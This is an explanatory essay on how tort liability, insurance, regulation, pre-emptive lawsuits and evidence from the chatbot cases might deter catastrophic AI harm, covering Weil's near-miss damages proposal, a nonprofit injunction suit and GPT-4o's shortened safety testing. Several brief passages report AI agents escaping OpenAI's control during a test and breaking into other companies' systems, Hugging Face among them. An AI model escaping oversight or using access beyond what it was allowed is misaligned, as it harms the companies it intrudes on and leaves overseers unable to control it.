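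Courts also act after the harm, so liability prevents a disaster only if the company expects to pay. It may reasonably expect government help instead. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and set up a public fund, which paid victims about $7 billion. If humanity went extinct, there would be no plaintiffs or courts, so a company can expect to pay nothing for the worst outcome.

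Even the largest settlements are small compared with the cost of a catastrophe. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, recalls that the tobacco settlements of the 1990s cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The companies could pay over many years because people kept buying cigarettes.

### Charging for near misses

Punitive damages would add nothing after a catastrophe that had already bankrupted the company. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes using them earlier. When a developer causes an accident it can afford to pay for, the court would also make it pay damages for the much larger disaster it had risked.

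In the example above, the company ignores $9 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm each year. Suppose that the same weakness in its models has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a smaller accident, with $20 million in damage. To make up the difference, a court would have to add this amount whenever the accident happened:

$9 billion ÷ 1/10 = $90 billion

The company could afford that, and over time it would pay an average of $9 billion a year. If such accidents were rarer, with a 1 in 200 chance each year, the sum would rise to $1.8 trillion, which the company couldn't pay either. With these figures, the proposal works fully only if the small accident is at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe.

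The Constitution may be a more immediate obstacle. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable, and in this example they are 4,500 times the compensation. The Court has also forbidden juries to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. Weil's best precedent is from 1993, when the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But that award was only about 526 times the compensation, and the scheme was deliberate.

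A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Experts disagree enormously about that chance, and an estimate ten times higher would make the award roughly ten times larger.

In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts another criticism, that companies might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He would therefore base the extra damages largely on how closely the two risks are connected, so that a company could save money only by reducing both.

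Teaching a model to respond better to suicidal teenagers probably does little to stop it from helping somebody make a virus, so most of the families in the chatbot cases would get little or nothing extra under Weil's formula. The Hugging Face break-in, which did little damage but involved agents escaping OpenAI's control, is much closer to the kind of case he has in mind, and Hugging Face would have been the natural plaintiff.

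Large awards for near misses could also discourage companies from looking for them. Careful testing may produce the evidence plaintiffs need to show that a developer knew about a danger, and that knowledge can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI than in industries where regulators require tests. Strict liability would not solve the problem, because a company would still have reason to avoid creating evidence that its model caused harm.

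### Insurance and regulation

Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous abilities increase, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). An insurer with billions at stake would want to inspect the developer's safeguards before anything went wrong. But Anthropic warned in the registration statement for its share sale that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A $50 billion policy would cover only 0.5% of the $10 trillion disaster. If the annual risk were 1 in 1,000, the policy's fair price would be $50 million a year, far below the expected harm of $10 billion a year.

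Companies could cover each other's liabilities. After a serious accident, American nuclear operators have to pay into a shared fund, which together with their own insurance provides about $16 billion. Five AI developers worth $1 trillion each could in theory provide $5 trillion, and each would have a strong reason to watch the others. That would still be only half the cost of the disaster, and the developers' shares might well collapse when it happened. The law also limits what nuclear operators owe, and Congress would decide what to do about the rest.

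Regulation doesn't depend on what a company can pay, because officials can stop the company before it causes harm. Chen and colleagues compared regulation with liability in an economic model of AI products. They found that making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can improve safety, which supports part of Weil's idea. But when research could specifically reduce extreme risks, liability could not produce the best result, and regulation could do better.

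Ramakrishnan similarly concludes that the government or neutral experts should have the power to ensure that developers investigate and reduce the risks of their models. New laws in California and New York require developers to disclose their safety protocols, which is much less than he proposes. Participants in RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise treated courts as one of six tools, alongside measures such as rules for particular industries.

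### Suing before anything happens

If no company can pay for a catastrophe, the obvious alternative is to ask a judge to prevent it. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported in September 2026 that lawyers were cautious about such suits. Two months later, the four nonprofits filed one. They want the court to bar the five companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems as of 12 November 2026, and from letting AI do research on its own to build more capable AI (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*).

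To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii because they feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2010, partly because a speculative fear of future harm doesn't give anyone standing. A judge can also reject a case as unripe if the dispute depends on events that may never happen.

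Smaller present harms can sometimes get a plaintiff into court. In 1978 the Supreme Court allowed neighbours of two planned nuclear plants to challenge the limit on what operators would pay after an accident. It relied on immediate effects, such as the warming of nearby lakes, and did not decide whether the risk of an accident would have been enough. It then upheld the limit.

The nonprofits sued in a California state court, where the federal rules on standing don't apply. The Unfair Competition Law requires plaintiffs to have lost money or property. California's highest court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to respond to a practice that threatens its mission, though money spent just to bring the lawsuit doesn't count. The nonprofits may therefore have standing, unlike the men who feared the black hole.

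The nonprofits would still have to convince a judge that serious harm is likely enough to justify an order now. Executives' warnings help less here than they would after a disaster. Amodei's 25 per cent estimate has no date attached and isn't about a particular model, so a judge can't use it to predict what will happen if Anthropic releases its next one. Hetzscholdt also objects that the nonprofits treat an incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. He points out that people use aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict perfectly, because they can manage the risks.

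California judges may also decline cases under this law that would require them to set complicated economic policy, and an order freezing a whole industry's research would surely do that. Such an order would not bind developers in China or anywhere else outside the court's reach. As of early December, no judge appears to have ruled on the request.

A narrower request would have a better chance. The July break-in has already happened, so a judge could order OpenAI to keep its monitoring on and its test agents offline without deciding how likely humanity is to survive.

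## Could the documents serve as evidence after a catastrophe?

After a catastrophe, the victims' lawyers would want to know how the developer decided to release the model. By then, the chatbot cases may have produced thousands of pages about how the same company released earlier models. A jury might never see most of those pages, because courts have strict rules about using one event to prove something about another.

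### Which documents would still matter?

Much of the evidence the families seek concerns how GPT-4o talked to users, such as its flattery or its replies to suicidal teenagers. This evidence soon becomes less relevant because developers keep replacing their models. A jury considering a blackout caused by escaped AI agents would learn little from how an old chatbot talked to a teenager.

Evidence about how a company makes decisions should stay relevant for longer. If its chief executive can overrule staff who want to delay one model's launch, the same is probably true for the next model. But people leave and procedures change. Three of the OpenAI leaders who feature in accounts of the GPT-4o launch, Mira Murati, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, have since left, so the company could say that its current managers work differently.

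The GPT-4o tests squeezed into a single week were part of OpenAI's new protocol for catastrophic risks, according to a July 2024 *Washington Post* report reprinted by the Sun Journal. The company defined these as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. A member of the testing team told the *Post* that he had raised the tight schedule with Murati and other leaders in April. They agreed to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the results were alarming. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, but that afterwards the team told itself, "Let's not do it again." OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners".

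The records of that week may therefore be more useful to the victims of a later catastrophe than to the Raines, who have to connect them to a suicide. Other families still repeat the Raines' claim that OpenAI replaced months of testing with that single week, as in Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). The *Post* doesn't mention months of testing, and only OpenAI's original test plan would show whether the claim is true.

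A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when safety experts accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its own framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). OpenAI denied that the framework required them in that case. Someone suing over a later model would want to know who at OpenAI decides what the framework requires, and whether that person has ever stopped a launch.

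### Earlier incidents

In California, lawyers can use evidence of other accidents to prove a defect, its cause or what the company knew, if the circumstances were similar and not too remote. The Supreme Court of California stated this rule in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974). Federal courts apply much the same test, which they call substantial similarity.

*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), the Autopilot case that ended in a $243 million verdict, shows how the test works for software that keeps changing. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida let the jury hear about three earlier crashes, although Tesla objected that they involved other car models and other versions of Autopilot. In all three, the driver had stopped paying attention (one was watching a film and another was asleep), and the system had failed to prevent it. Bloom excluded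 229 other crashes because the plaintiffs hadn't supplied basic facts, such as the model of the car or what it had hit. In a later order, she let the jury see Tesla's admission naming 18 of these crashes, but nothing else about them.

Bloom looked mainly at how the crashes happened. Suppose a man gets instructions for making a virus by wearing down a chatbot's refusals over a long conversation. The Raines say that ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long conversations with their son, so a judge might accept his chats as a similar incident despite the difference in harm. The chats also include the details that Bloom called for, such as dates and the model version. But they would be useless in a case about agents that escaped during a test.

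Past incidents are easier to use as evidence when they are offered only to show notice, meaning that the company had been warned. In *Pukt et al v. Nexgrill Industries, Inc* (2016), a family sued in federal district court in New Hampshire after their gas grill set fire to their house. They wanted to tell the jury that 181 customers had returned the same model because of fires. Nobody had recorded how those fires started, so the judge accepted the returns as proof of notice but not of a defect. In *Ward v. General Motors L.L.C* (2017), part of the litigation over General Motors' ignition switches, the federal district court for the Southern District of New York likewise admitted 56 of 60 other incidents for notice only. Another ruling in that litigation, *Mazzocchi v. General Motors LLC et al*, found that evidence about one car, the Cobalt, could be used in claims about other cars to help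 show what the company knew.

### Later fixes

Federal courts don't let juries treat a safeguard added after an accident as an admission that the company should have had one before. The notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2010) cite a Victorian judge who mocked the idea that people must have been foolish earlier because they have since learned better. The main reason for the rule is that companies might otherwise put off repairs. Lawyers can still use a fix for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

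California's rule covers only negligence and "culpable conduct", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code* (2025). In 1974 the Supreme Court of California held that it doesn't apply to strict liability. The court let a passenger injured in a crash show that the vehicle's maker later replaced its aluminium gear box with an iron one. The majority thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a defect in place just to avoid creating evidence. Justice Clark dissented, arguing that car makers change hundreds of things every year for many reasons. AI developers could say the same about their updates. The families can probably use OpenAI's newer safeguards to support their design claims, but only if ChatGPT counts as a product.

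Even the federal rule wouldn't help a developer much after a catastrophe, because it covers only changes made after the harm the plaintiff is suing over. If OpenAI added a safeguard in 2026 because of a suicide, the victims of an epidemic in 2030 could cite it. OpenAI also told the *Post* that it had committed to allowing more time for testing after GPT-4o. If it then rushed testing of a model that caused a disaster, that commitment would be damaging evidence.

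### Advice from lawyers

Confidential requests for legal advice, and the advice itself, are normally privileged, but a company loses the privilege if it used the advice to further a fraud or similar misconduct. In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams applied this crime-fraud exception to four Meta documents in D.C. Superior Court's *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. The documents describe lawyers telling researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" work on the harm to teenagers while Meta was facing lawsuits on that subject. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice in this way, which is much less than proof. Meta answered that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

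Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and upheld the privilege. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, explains that the federal judge relied on the fact that both the original and the altered research had survived. In July the District's highest court refused to overturn Williams's order because it saw no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), so lawyers in Washington can use documents that remain privileged in California.

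The Los Angeles court allowed the plaintiffs to comment on the research and on Meta's failure to publish it. By the same reasoning, a developer's lawyers couldn't withhold the fact that the developer had cancelled a test, though they could withhold their advice about cancelling it.

Congress might be able to obtain more of the documents after a disaster. Its committees say that attorney-client privilege doesn't limit them, according to King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege*. But in July 2026 a federal appeals court reaffirmed that privileges of this kind apply to congressional subpoenas, as Baker McKenzie's *United States court reinforces duty to respond to congressional subpoenas* (2026) notes.

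The documents can serve as evidence only if they still exist and are accessible. Sealed material stays sealed unless a court reopens it, and a company may delete its own copies once no current or likely lawsuit requires it to keep them. The fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to retain records about the break-ins by its agents, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, so whether the GPT-4o launch records are preserved depends mostly on the lawsuits brought by families and states.

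### A memo about a shortened test

Suppose that in 2027 a test manager at an AI company sends her boss a memo recommending that the company delay the launch of its new chatbot. The company had planned to spend 14 weeks testing whether the chatbot would encourage self-harm, but the chief executive has moved the launch forward to beat a rival, and her team now has one week. Her boss replies that the date is fixed. A bereaved family obtains the exchange in discovery and reads it out at trial. In 2031 a man uses the company's latest model to make a virus that kills thousands of people, and the victims' lawyers offer the memo as evidence.

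The memo isn't privileged, because the manager was doing her job and not asking for legal advice. It may be hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. Federal courts let plaintiffs use an employee's statements about her own work against her employer. California courts generally require that she had authority to speak for the company, so they would be more likely to admit an email from the chief executive. Plaintiffs could still use the manager's memo to prove that her boss received a warning, since that doesn't depend on whether she was right.

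The company's strongest objection would be that a test for self-harm has nothing to do with a virus. The grill case supports this objection. The family in that case also wanted to use fires in a second model with a different design to show that the maker had failed to test the whole series properly. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire refused, saying that similar testing didn't make the fires similar and that the evidence would confuse the jury and waste time. The victims could reply that they are offering evidence of a management decision, not another accident. They might cite a 1999 ruling in which the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let a jury see an internal report on product liability as proof of notice, over that company's objection that nobody had shown the accidents in it to be similar.

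Courts also forbid the argument that a company which cut corners once must have done it again. They do accept proof of an organisation's routine practice, but one memo doesn't establish a routine. Records of ten launches, with shortened tests in nine of them, might. The answer therefore depends on what the lawyers want to prove:

| Purpose of the memo | Would a judge admit it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
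| The 2031 model was defective | No | It concerns another model |
| The company shortened the 2031 tests too | Probably not | One decision isn't a routine |
| Managers knew that a launch date could override safety tests | Could go either way | It shows knowledge, but about a different danger |
| An executive was wrong to testify that the company never shortens tests | Probably | It contradicts the witness |
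| The company deserves punitive damages | Probably not | The Supreme Court has barred punishment for dissimilar conduct |

If the shortened test had been about biological weapons, there would be a much stronger case for admitting the memo to show what managers knew. GPT-4o's situation is roughly like this, because its rushed tests were about catastrophic risks.

The memo would probably be most useful before the trial, when the victims' lawyers could use it to decide whom to question and what to ask for, such as the planned and actual testing time for every model since 2027. If those records showed that the company planned 12 weeks of testing for the 2031 model and spent four days, the lawyers would hardly need the memo at trial.

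### Do lawsuits make companies write less down?

The National Law Review advises AI developers that a paper trail "will make or break a company". A record of thorough testing helps a company in court, but an employee's written worries hurt it. Careful companies therefore have a reason to test more and to discourage frank memos.

General Motors took about a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that it eventually linked to 124 deaths. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. A 2008 presentation had told staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "dangerous". This probably made it harder for GM's own engineers to see the problem. Tesla's reaction to the Autopilot verdict is more ambiguous. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal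 “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) says Tesla settled a series of other cases and retired the Autopilot name, but neither step is evidence about its testing.

Social media companies' own research has been used against them. Bloomberg reported that lawyers at a 2025 hearing quoted a TikTok document about the "slot machine effect" of its design. The advice to Meta's researchers is the clearest sign of how companies respond. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls such advice routine and cites a guide for company lawyers titled *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. The Chamber reasonably argues that lawyers can stop one employee's speculation from looking like the company's conclusion, but safety warnings often begin as that kind of speculation.

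Anaesthesia is a more hopeful example. In the 1980s American anaesthetists, who were paying very high insurance premiums, began to study insurers' files on closed malpractice claims. They found many patients whose breathing had failed without anyone noticing in time. The profession adopted stricter monitoring standards and deaths fell sharply, though better drugs and training also helped. This was possible only because insurers opened their files, and neither Character.AI nor Google has done so since settling. Anaesthesia may also be unusual, since most of the 37 malpractice studies that Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed in 2020 found no link between a greater risk of being sued and better care.

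In aviation, learning from mistakes is largely separate from assigning blame. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and regulators usually waive the penalty if the mistake was unintentional. Congress also bars lawyers in damages suits from using the national accident board's reports, which is why the Autopilot jury didn't see them. This encourages candour but disadvantages victims. If Congress created a similar board for AI, victims' lawyers might be unable to show a jury the best account of a disaster.

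Nobody seems to have measured how the chatbot suits affect AI developers' records. Judging by the car and social media industries, the suits will probably lead to more formal test reports and fewer written objections from staff, though later victims would need the objections most. Developers may also publish less, since the Raines built much of their case on rules and test scores that OpenAI had chosen to release. A legal duty to record the planned and actual length of every safety test would give companies less choice about what they record.

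### Do the cases pull safety work towards what juries see?

A company facing dozens of suits over suicides has a reason to move its safety staff to that problem, although an epidemic would kill far more people. Suppose a developer has 50 safety researchers and allows one week for testing before a launch. Ten of them test how the model treats distressed users, and 40 test for catastrophic misuse. If the company loses a suicide case and moves 15 people from misuse to distress, testing for misuse falls from 40 researcher-weeks to 25.

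The usual reply is that both kinds of testing depend on the same launch decisions. If the verdict also makes the company wait four weeks before each launch, the remaining 25 people have 100 researcher-weeks to test for misuse, two and a half times as much as before. This is a good reply as long as the lawsuits change the schedule.

They may not. The Raines complain about the rushed launch, but the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that they asked for measures such as age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm. OpenAI could do all of that and still give its testers only a week. When it delayed a model, Astra, in August 2026, it was working to strengthen its security after its agents had broken into other companies' systems.

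A verdict would put more pressure on launch decisions if the jury said it was punishing the rush to release GPT-4o. Juries often answer a list of written questions, so the families' lawyers could ask for a separate one on whether OpenAI was negligent in how it tested the model before release.
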